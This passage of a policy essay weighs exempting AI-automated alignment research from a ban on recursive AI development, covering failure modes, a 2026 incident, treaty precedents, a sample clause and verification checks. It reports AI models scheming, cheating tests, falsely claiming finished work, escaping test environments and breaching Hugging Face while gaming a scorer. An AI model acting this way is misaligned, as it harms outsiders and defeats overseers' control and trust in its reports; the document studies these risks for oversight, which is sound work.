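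2. If people could align a superintelligence without help, they could therefore also build an alignment MVP and use it for the rest of the work.
3. The reverse may be false. People might be able to build an alignment MVP but unable to align a superintelligence without it.

How much this helps depends on how much easier the MVP is to build than superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, because superintelligence would bring problems of its own, but he accepts that others may think nearly all the difficulty lies in building the MVP.

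People can still supervise an alignment MVP. Carlsmith suggests that they could evaluate the research as the AI produces it and intervene only when they find a problem. If they also chose the questions and decided which results to use on the next model, the work would still be AI-assisted research.

Carlsmith's argument also gets weaker as governments get better at slowing capabilities research. In a footnote, he says that with extreme restraint, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which would be human labour for a while. An effective red line would provide some of that restraint, but only on autonomous research. AI-assisted capabilities research could continue, and Anthropic expects it to compound even if people keep choosing its direction. Safety researchers would therefore still need AI to keep up.

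### How automated alignment research can fail

Carlsmith is not confident that the plan will work. He lists the ways it could fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Carlsmith's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough in principle | No amount of expert-level research solves the problem | Do not build superintelligence, or find ways to enhance human researchers |
| Not enough in practice | The AI could do the research, but the developer allows too little time, computing power or staff | No special answer: people have to make the time and the investment |
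| Lack of ability | The AI cannot do expert-level alignment research | Probably temporary, as an AI able to escape control could probably do such research |
| Lack of data or effort | The field is young, with few experts and examples to learn from, or nobody does the work of adapting AI to it | Create the data and do the work |
| Poor evaluation | People cannot tell good research from bad, so the AI flatters them, cheats or leaves them with no idea what to think | Start with research that experiments can check |
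| Scheming | The AI secretly pursues its own goals, and sabotages or withholds research | Use AIs that do not scheme, detect the scheming, or check and contain the AI's work |

Scheming makes the evaluation problem worse. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee has deliberately hidden. People usually have good reason to think their human colleagues aren't doing this, but they have less evidence of that kind about AIs. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. But he says the idea of getting alignment research from scheming AIs "should scare us", and that the first response should be to look for another plan.

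Even if AIs aren't scheming, some research is much harder to judge than other research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. The first aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. The second is ordinary science, where people judge experiments, interpretations and predictions, and have a good record of settling such questions. The third is "conceptual" research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Much alignment research is experimental, but setting an overall strategy or arguing that a system is safe is partly conceptual.

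Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialisms can arrive at those results by working with the AI. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. The programme is plausible, but Carlsmith leaves open how much such methods will achieve.

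He is also somewhat reassured that companies face similar evaluation problems when they automate other work, and have strong commercial reasons to solve them. This reassurance is limited because a company can rerun a capabilities experiment ruined by an AI's cheating, but may not get a second attempt if cheating leads it to trust a dangerous model.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on this danger. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that even if the agents are not scheming, their research could persuade people to deploy a dangerous model.

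The research, in their account, is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. This involves what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much evidence a test result provides about a model's behaviour outside the test. Another is combining many results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

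They give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence against scheming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the risk is about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers, even if otherwise competent, share a false assumption that makes them worthless as evidence. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, so an assessor who treated the papers as independent would underestimate it by a factor of roughly fifty.

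People make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why the mistakes of AI researchers may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AIs may make mistakes no person would think to look for. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that someone is testing it for scheming.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share the same blind spots.
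- Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully.
- Some arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

The paper's evidence from current models is about cheating and false reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The paper acknowledges that these errors are fairly easy to catch. The claim that subtler errors will escape human review is an argument about future systems, and nobody has measured how often this happens in alignment research.

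There are two main proposals for training agents to do such tasks well. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder task. Breaking up the judgement also leaves open how to combine answers that may share the same error.

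Carlsmith would reply that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, and judging work at that level should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. That helps with arguments too advanced for people to follow, but less with shared errors and the volume of work, which would be problems even if every agent worked at the level of a good human researcher.

### The limits of testing the results

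An essay from the same institute, *Automation collapse*, makes a narrower point about AI-designed training methods. Suppose an AI invents a method for training safe models, and people check it only by testing the models it produces. To be confident in the method, they need one of two things:

- They can work out what the AI did and why the result should be safe. They are then checking the AI's reasoning as well as its results, which may be hard.
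- They can have a good argument that the whole arrangement of AI researcher, research environment and tests would catch an unsafe model. People then have to write and defend that argument themselves, as they would for a method of their own design.

The "collapse" means that people still have to make the same safety argument as they did before this kind of automation. The automation can still speed up progress a great deal because the AI does the searching. But the essay recommends that developers write the safety argument before they start, partly because the automation may also accelerate work on riskier models.

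The essay also recommends asking whether less automation would do. A more restricted setup is easier to analyse and secure, and it can use weaker models, which are less likely to be misaligned. For example, a developer might want an agent to run open-ended experiments that reveal when a model misbehaves, but it may be enough to train one model to rewrite situations until another misbehaves in them. The essay does not claim that a simpler version always exists.

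A reader's comment under the essay adds that even if people read the AI's reasoning, they need grounds for thinking they would reject a bad argument. If so, people must make a safety argument however the work is checked, and an exemption that let AI do all the checking would leave nobody to make it.

### How much of alignment research has a score

One reply is that developers can start by giving AI agents problems that have an objective score. The agents' success in Anthropic's August experiment is good evidence that this can work.

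Alignment is harder to measure than capability, as Lermen argues, because nobody can safely give a model the power to betray people to find out whether it would. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and that their results may not carry over to open-ended research. They add that people have to rework the benchmarks for more capable models because the old tasks become too easy.

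Scored work also involves decisions that the score doesn't measure. An automated red-teamer has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a test and how to interpret what the model does. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design the measures themselves, in which case a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that used it.

| Alignment work | How people can judge it | Does it need an exemption for autonomous work? |
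|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure, such as sycophancy | Benchmarks, some of them hidden from the agents | No: people can set the tests and review the best methods |
| Explaining why a model misbehaves | Further experiments and predictions | Usually not, though human review limits the pace |
| Designing new measures of alignment | Partly by experiment, partly by judgement | Only if AI also decides which measures to trust |
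| Deciding whether a model is safe enough to use | Mostly by judgement | Only if people give up the decision |

No one seems to have measured how much alignment research falls into each row. Whatever the shares, the reply about scored problems does not support exempting autonomous work. People can supervise work on such problems with little effort, so developers can automate most of the labour without crossing the red line.

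### The Hugging Face incident

Evaluations are safety research, but they can harm outsiders. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

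OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

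OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. It had said earlier that the models had no malicious intent and were pursuing the evaluation problem. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's later findings, as described in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), suggest instead that the models were trying to trick the automated system that scored their answers, and that the attack became part of their research into how to do it. On either account, the models were pursuing a good score, the same weakness Anthropic's agents showed on a much smaller scale in April.

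People had a chance to stop the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not halt the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that a company's security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

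METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for its investigation because analysing the records by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time available. The team found agents unreliable at this kind of work. It did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. Ball and Bowkis and colleagues are therefore both right: people need AI to oversee AI at this scale, and how people will check the AI's conclusions is a real worry.

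The agents in the incident were taking a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they were designing a successor. The red line on recursion would therefore not have prohibited the evaluation, and no exemption would have been needed. But a rule that protected any project with a safety purpose would have protected this one, despite its poor containment. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

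### Three possible policies

States could keep the red line as first stated, with no exemption and a vague boundary. They could instead promise not to sabotage safety research in which people choose the questions and check the results before using them on the next research model. Strictly speaking, the line already allows such work, so this promise would mainly settle borderline cases. States could also extend the exemption to safety research in which AI chooses the questions and checks the results.

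| Policy | Benefit for safety | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | No autonomous project can shelter behind a safety label | Developers may avoid or conceal useful work near the edge of the line, while supervised capabilities research continues |
| Exemption for assisted work | Developers can use many agents on problems whose results people can check | Human review limits the pace, especially on problems that are hard to judge |
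| Exemption for autonomous work | Safety research could keep pace with very fast capabilities research | Hidden errors could pass from one model to the next, and methods could spill over into capabilities |

Having no exemption would do the most damage to ordinary safety research. A developer that regularly used agents for safety post-training could not be sure how a rival would classify that work. It could avoid the risk by automating less of its safety work, but it would have no similar reason to cut back on supervised coding or model-building.

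An exemption for autonomous safety research could let capabilities research continue too. Carlsmith agrees that the idea of using AI for safety could give cover to dangerous capabilities work, but he would look for other ways to prevent this. He also argues that spillover from safety work would add little to capabilities because companies already spend so much on them. Both replies are weaker when a red line is in force. Developers would have a strong reason to relabel forbidden research as safety work, and spillover from autonomous safety work would matter more if other autonomous research had stopped.

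The exemption for assisted work is therefore the best of the three on present evidence. It allows the kind of research agents have succeeded at and keeps people responsible for the judgements agents have not shown they can make. Its main weakness is that human review can become a formality, as the missed warnings at OpenAI suggest. Reviewers need the authority to stop the work and enough time to understand it.

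### How the pace of AI affects the choice

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how the choice could change if time ran short. Its alignment roadmap, a rough draft that accompanies its "AI 2040" plans, is mostly about Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. The company would assign safety work in four phases:

1. People prepare, with limited help from AI, until AI has roughly tripled the pace of AI research labour.
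2. AI does more and more of the safety work, under controls designed to cope with models that may be scheming.
3. Once models are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research, the company stops making them more capable. It spends most of its lead making them trustworthy.
4. The company hands over to AI the development of successors, the safety work and the strategic decisions.

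A company with a larger lead could pause earlier, while its models are weaker and easier to control. In Plan D, where a safety team cannot slow its own company down, the team might have to wait for more capable models before it could finish basic safety work. More time therefore means less reliance on powerful AI that people do not yet trust.

Even Plan C depends on human supervision until the last phase. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck during the pause. More capable models would not produce more usable research, because the company would have to hold them back until people understood their results. An exemption for assisted work would cover most of the first three phases, provided people kept control of the research questions and the checks.

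The fourth phase would be a recursion, and even an exemption for autonomous safety research would not cover it, because the AIs would also be building more capable successors. The authors say that Plan C's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and they recommend it only for a company with little time. For a government that can still negotiate, this is a better reason to seek more time than to exempt autonomous research in advance.

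Better evidence about agents' judgement could change whether autonomous research should be exempt. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of unfamiliar, finished research projects and comparing how well they and human researchers continue the work. They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. States would have a much better reason to extend the exemption to autonomous work if reviewers reliably found the errors and agents matched experts on questions without a score.

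## Writing an exemption

The most workable exemption would have three requirements: developers register each safety project in advance, people choose its research problem, and people approve the results before a model trained using those results can do AI research. An exemption based on purpose alone would be simpler but much weaker, because almost any AI experiment can serve a safety purpose.

No government appears to have drafted such an exemption. The closest proposals are a draft treaty, Amodei's waiting period and some bills in the US Congress, which would all restrict AI development by law. An exemption from the red line would instead be a state's promise not to sabotage a rival's work, so the state making it has to be able to check that the terms are being met. Two arms-control treaties have exempted defensive work from a ban, with very different results.

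### Two treaties that exempt defensive work

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty sets no numerical limit on how much, and it created no body to inspect states. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state might have a veto.

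The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did medical research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Other governments had suspected it, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect Soviet facilities.

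The American disputes show that a purpose clause causes trouble even when a state may be acting in good faith. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on three secret US projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts, and defence intelligence officials planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax developed in Russia. Officials said the projects were defensive because they showed what an enemy could do. Critics replied that the treaty bans delivery devices in a separate paragraph, which has no exception for defence. A safety team that trains a deceptive model to study deception is in a similar position.

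The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also exempts protective work but attaches numbers to it. The strictest limits, in Part VI of its Verification Annex, apply to the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX:

| Where | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | Yes |
| A "single small-scale facility" | Reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each, with a combined limit of 500 litres for those over 5 litres | Yes |
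| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg per year | Yes |
| Facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg per year each | Yes, above 100 g |
| Small laboratories for the same three uses | Under 100 g per year each | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts small laboratories from inspection if they work on medicine, but not if they work on protection against chemical weapons, so a country has to declare even a few grams of sarin made to test gas masks. The negotiators gave work labelled defensive more scrutiny than work labelled medical, and an AI treaty could reasonably give extra scrutiny to work labelled "safety".

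The quantity limits are harder to apply to AI research, because a training method discovered in a small experiment can improve a model of any size, whereas a few kilograms of nerve agent can do only limited harm. The requirements to declare the work and confine it to known sites are easier to apply.

AI researchers have drawn on the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly as a model for enforcement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, use it as a precedent for declarations, transfer bans and inspections. The comparison with the two treaties' exemptions for defensive work is an inference from the treaty texts and their history, and those researchers do not propose it.

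### What a draft AI treaty allows

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, by limiting the size of training runs and the research that makes training more effective.

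The size limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform:

- Below 10²² FLOP, training needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both countries have to approve the run, which may use only techniques on an agreed list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10²³.

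The research rules cover work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify this research as either *controlled*, which developers could continue if they let the body monitor and review it, or *prohibited*, which they would have to stop. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

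The draft does not put alignment research in either category. The international body could authorise exceptions to the training limits for "safety evaluations", even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either country could veto an exception. Evaluations are only part of safety research, and a new alignment method might well count as a better way of training general-purpose models.

Anthropic's August experiments show how this would work. On an H100, a common AI chip, each half-hour training run in the main experiment would use less than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than 1/5,000 of the level that requires approval. But a week-long search on 96 H100s at full speed would use about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the draft's definition of a training run is broad enough to count the whole search as one run. If the search were counted that way, it would need approval and could use only listed techniques. Since the agents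 were looking for new methods, their work would probably need an exception.

Scher and colleagues oppose relying on automated alignment research to shorten the halt. They accept that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early human-level AIs might be unable to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need either AIs that are already aligned or a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones.

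Their main safeguard is to stop before AI can automate research. They concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models were capable enough for this difficulty to matter much. The 2026 experiments make that assumption hard to rely on, so an exemption also needs rules for how developers use models they already have.

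### Six ways to word it

An exemption could depend on why developers do the research, which projects they run, which models the research affects, how much computing power it uses, where it takes place or who makes the decisions.

| Basis of the exemption | What it permits | Which plans survive | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any research meant to improve safety, even if fully autonomous | Anthropic's alignment projects; the alignment work of OpenAI's planned 2028 researcher | Instructions, tests, training data and later uses of the results |
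| Approved projects | Listed projects only | Anthropic's projects on chosen problems; OpenAI's research intern, one listed task at a time | The registered plan, and code and logs to compare with it |
| Frozen models | Research on named models, with results kept out of the next model | Anthropic's experiments on open models, but not their use in Claude | Digital fingerprints of the models, and a record of what went into the next one |
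| Human decision | Research that people direct and check | OpenAI's intern; Anthropic's projects; the 2028 researcher only if people keep both roles | Who decided what, on what evidence, and how often they refused |
| Compute quota | Any safety research within the quota | Small experiments; larger plans only in part | Chip counts and records of what each chip was doing |
| Joint facility | Research at a shared site | None as now described, unless developers move the work there | What enters and leaves, and whether similar work continues elsewhere |

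Google DeepMind's plans are too vague to place in the table. None of these exemptions would fully permit Anthropic's "closing the loop", in which Claude builds its own successors, because that work is not limited to safety research.

### Purpose

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period bars a new frontier model from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The rule depends on the aim of the research, not its effect. It would permit Claude to look for a cheaper way to run the models that monitor other AIs, even though the same method could make research agents cheaper. Häggström objects that the wait is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursion takes off, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

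Small differences in wording can change what an exemption allows. NTV describes the exception in Amodei's proposed law as covering only testing, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it as covering safety work in general. The broader version would let a new model work on its successor's alignment training for the whole waiting period.

Purpose clauses also fail to cover accidents. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. They note that the ban is not worded to prevent someone from making such a laser by accident, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent accidental creation. An autonomous laboratory doing genuine safety research could also produce a much more capable model by accident.

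### Approved projects

With a list, the argument about purpose happens before the work starts, when a rival can object without accusing anyone of cheating. Scher's later catalogue of ways to verify research limits, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), includes having developers register their plans for controlled research and submit them for review.

The list would have to name research problems rather than methods, because no committee could have approved each of the August agents' 1,600 or so methods beforehand. But a problem as broad as "make models more reliable" would cover much of AI research, so a usable entry would name a specific failure, the tests that measure it and the models the agents may train.

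Whoever controls the list could abuse it. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed limits to slow research at every company except one it favours. Under a treaty, a state could similarly veto its rival's projects. Approving projects by default unless someone objects within a fixed period would reduce that risk, though an independent referee would still need to judge any objections.

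### Frozen models

Under a freeze, developers could study only models that exist on an agreed date, and could not use the findings to train the next model that does research. The exemption would therefore cover no recursion. A freeze would suit research on why models misbehave and tests of methods that developers might want to use later.

But Anthropic could find a way to make models less deceptive and then have to train the next Claude without it. The frozen models would also become outdated, and a method that works on them might not work on more capable ones.

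Enforcement is also uneven. An inspector can check whether a developer has copied a dataset or code into its next model, but it is much harder to show that an engineer read about a method and then wrote a similar one. A permanent bar would therefore encourage developers to evade it, while a bar that ends when people approve the result would give them a legitimate way to use that result.

### Human decision

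Many existing proposals rely on human involvement. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 20 experts, points out that nobody has settled what makes human approval meaningful.

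American bills have the same gap. Congressman Ro Khanna wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives "without human input", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Read literally, that would allow a project whose only human input is someone pressing a button once a week. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Casar would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not mention an exemption for safety research.

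A stricter rule would specify who must approve the work, what they must examine, and that they can reject it. Developers could still undermine the rule by giving reviewers too little time or by having an AI write the summary that reviewers approve. An inspector could look for signs of this, such as a reviewer who approves hundreds of results a day and has never rejected one.

Requiring human decisions limits what a developer can gain by passing off capabilities research as safety research. People would still have to choose the problem and check the result, so the exemption would protect only supervised work, which the red line mostly allows anyway. Under a purpose clause, the same deception could protect a full recursion.

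### Compute quotas

Quotas are attractive because they replace disputed wording with a number. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

A quota large enough for serious safety research would also be large enough for valuable capabilities research, because much important AI research needs little computing capacity. Scher reports an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less capacity than eight H100s provide. That is far less than the week-long August runs used.

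Even a quota of 1% of OpenAI's computing power would allow the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, on Chan and colleagues' central estimate. A fixed quota would also allow more work over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years the same quota could train nine times as many models of that ability.

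Chan and colleagues suggest two other quantitative measures. Lawmakers could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. This would address rivals' worries about speed more directly than a limit on chips would. Lawmakers could also allocate computing power to alignment research, alongside tax incentives and prizes. Those allocations would support the research without exempting it, and a rival could not tell from them whether the research was autonomous. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI. He would block the training or release of models that pass a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

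### A joint facility

A shared laboratory would reassure a rival most, because the rival's own scientists would work there and receive the results. Even if the safety research also advanced capabilities, neither side would gain a secret lead. The laboratory could also run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, as Chan and colleagues suggest, to keep AI agents from escaping and make the models hard to steal.

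*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a model for running such a place, though the project it describes is not specifically international. The project's board would set red lines on how much authority AI systems may have, and oversight would increase as the systems sped up research. The project would also plan how to use automated research for safety as well as capabilities.

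States could share results without running a joint facility. In Plan A, the scenario recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Frontier training datacentres would have to publish their activity, including training methods and alignment techniques.

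A joint site could become a cover for a larger programme at home, much as Biopreparat's civilian research helped to hide its military work. Scientists could learn a method at the site and use it in a national laboratory. Developers would also have to give foreign staff access to their best models, or study weaker ones and accept less useful results. A joint facility is therefore better suited to a few high-risk projects than to everyday safety work.

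### A sample clause

Registration, human decision and a temporary bar on results make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Registration tells a rival what to expect, human decision limits the harm from a false label, and the bar on results puts the most careful check just before the work could affect a successor. A clause might read:

> 1. No party shall disrupt, or threaten to disrupt, AI safety research that meets these terms:
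>
>    (a) Before the research starts, the developer registers the safety problem, the models to be studied, the tests of success and the maximum number of AI agents.
>
>    (b) Named people choose the problem and can stop the research at any time.
>
>    (c) If the project's methods, data or code help to train a model, the developer does not use that model for AI research until named reviewers from outside the project have examined them, rerun the main tests, measured the effect on general capability and approved the results in writing.
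>
>    (d) The developer keeps records of these decisions and shows them to inspectors.
>
> 2. If inspectors find a breach, the developer pauses the project until it has corrected the breach.
>
> 3. Research outside these terms has no protection under this clause, whatever its purpose.

The second paragraph uses another of Chan and colleagues' options, the ability to pause specific AI research workloads. A rival could then demand a pause instead of resorting to sabotage. The third paragraph does not classify all other research as recursion, so the red line would still permit ordinary AI-assisted work, but no explicit promise would cover it.

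Anthropic's August work on sycophancy would qualify for the exemption with little change. The company could have registered the failure, the open model, the benchmarks, and the limit of five agents working on methods at once, plus the four agents that searched the literature. People chose the problem. The bar in (c) would not apply as long as the results were not used in any model that does research.

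**A doubtful project.** Suppose a developer adopts Sonnet 5's work on an early Opus 4.8 as its standard method for training new models to be safe. Each new model would soon do research itself, so (c) would apply every time. Reviewers could manage one dataset like Sonnet 5's, since reading its roughly 2,400 examples at two minutes each would take one person 80 hours. If a larger project produced 50 such datasets for the final model, reading them would take 4,000 hours, or about a month for 25 people.

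The developer would want to check a sample instead, or have AI do most of the reading. The clause does not specify how large a sample is enough, so the parties would have to agree on that before signing. They would also have to decide how large a gain in general capability should prevent approval, since the clause requires measuring the gain but sets no limit.

The clause would protect the project if people chose which failures to work on and the reviewers did their job. The project would lose that protection if the agents chose the failures, or if the reviewers only approved a summary that an AI had written.

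## Checking that an exempted project stays within its terms

Inspectors with good access could probably confirm that a registered safety project keeps to most of its terms. They could not rule out small undeclared projects, and those will become harder to find as AI takes over more of the research.

Anyone checking an exemption has to establish whether automated AI research is going on and whether it is the permitted kind. Chips, electricity use and staff lists are evidence of research, but not of its kind. Under the sample clause, whether the research is permitted depends on whether the developer registered the project, who chose the problem and who approved the results. The evidence of these decisions is in registers, code, logs and the memories of staff. Basing the test on decisions helps inspectors, because it is easier to find out who approved a dataset than why the developer wanted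 it.

### Why most proposals only look for research

Most verification methods are designed for agreements that would ban or cap AI development. Under such an agreement, a large undeclared training run is a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors only have to find it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and deployment. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers overlap, so someone who defeats one may still be caught by another. But the paper considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips, and much of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. These checks could help establish how much computing a datacentre did, but they would not show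 whether an alignment project had become a capabilities project.

Scher addresses the problem more directly, asking how governments could verify limits on research itself. His 28 mechanisms cover hidden projects, declared organisations, declared chips and the spread of dangerous models. He leaves open which research an agreement would ban, so most of the mechanisms are for finding research that someone else has already defined as forbidden.

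Software could classify what a chip is doing from its power draw, its memory use and the identity of the user. How difficult this would be depends on what the agreement bans. If it banned all new training, the software would only have to distinguish training from running finished models. Scher warns that most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce. An exemption for safety research would be especially hard to enforce, because the same training program can serve safety or capabilities.

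### Six checks on a registered project

Six of Scher's mechanisms could provide evidence about what kind of research a declared project is doing.

| Check | Precedent | Difficulty, according to Scher | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration of research plans | Ethics boards for research on people; review of clinical trials | It is hard to predict what research will lead to | Could start soon |
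| AI-assisted code review | Tools that scan code for bugs and security flaws | Inspectors must know that every required review happens, and that the reviewing AI is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check | Tools exist but need adapting |
| Resident auditors | Full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | None given | Could start soon |
| Monitoring what models are asked to do | AI companies' own filters for prohibited uses | Users or models can disguise the work; only monitored chips are covered | Needs significant research |
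| Review of training runs for new methods | None given | Only monitored chips are covered | Needs significant research |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | None given | Researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and models can recognise tests | Usable now, but only as a prompt for further investigation |

Scher discusses readiness only in general terms. He thinks whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements of compliance would be straightforward, while checks on how chips are used need significant research first. Those checks include monitoring requests and reviewing training runs. The other entries in the last column are inferences from his descriptions and precedents.

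Registration lets inspectors compare the work with what the developer said it would do. If a developer registered five agents and a set of sycophancy tests, but the logs show fifty agents and a reasoning benchmark, inspectors can identify the mismatch without having to judge the developer's intentions. Scher adds that registration mainly prevents accidental violations, and that a developer who deliberately bypasses it has few excuses, because doing so is itself a flagrant breach. It is hard to predict where research will lead, but this matters less under the sample clause than under a ban, because reviewers also check the results before the developer uses them.

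AI-assisted code review could make that comparison across far more work than people could read. An AI would examine a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents. To protect trade secrets, it would report only findings relevant to compliance. Scher gives the example of an alert that some code contains a new training algorithm. For an exempted project, the AI would check whether the code trains the registered model on the registered problem. Claude did similar checks in Anthropic's August experiment, but it was checking the company's own agents. Two rival states would need a reviewing AI that both trusted, and neither would readily trust one that the other had trained.

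Monitoring what models are used for could reveal unregistered work. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories) would scan the prompts, tool use and outputs of each session on a monitored chip. Scher expects it to be easy to add AI research to the uses these classifiers already detect, but much harder to prove to an outsider that every session passes through them.

An exemption creates a further problem for the classifiers. They could flag any AI research under a ban, but the red line permits most AI-assisted research. A developer could help by labelling each session of a registered project with the project's number. The classifiers could then flag labelled sessions that stray from the registered problem, and unlabelled ones in which agents seem to be directing themselves.

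Resident auditors are probably the best check on whether people really choose the problems and review the results. They can ask the person who approved a dataset what was in it, whereas a log might record only the approval. Scher names no weaknesses, but two seem likely. Auditors would see methods a rival would want, so their nationality would be a difficult issue. Auditors who work beside the same staff for years may also become reluctant to accuse them.

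Scher proposes reviewing training runs because a laboratory might make a discovery on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. The cluster's owner would have to submit all the code for a run, and inspectors would look for new methods. Under the sample clause, they would look for methods and data from safety projects that the reviewers had not approved. Training runs are a natural place to check because training a new frontier model takes a very large cluster.

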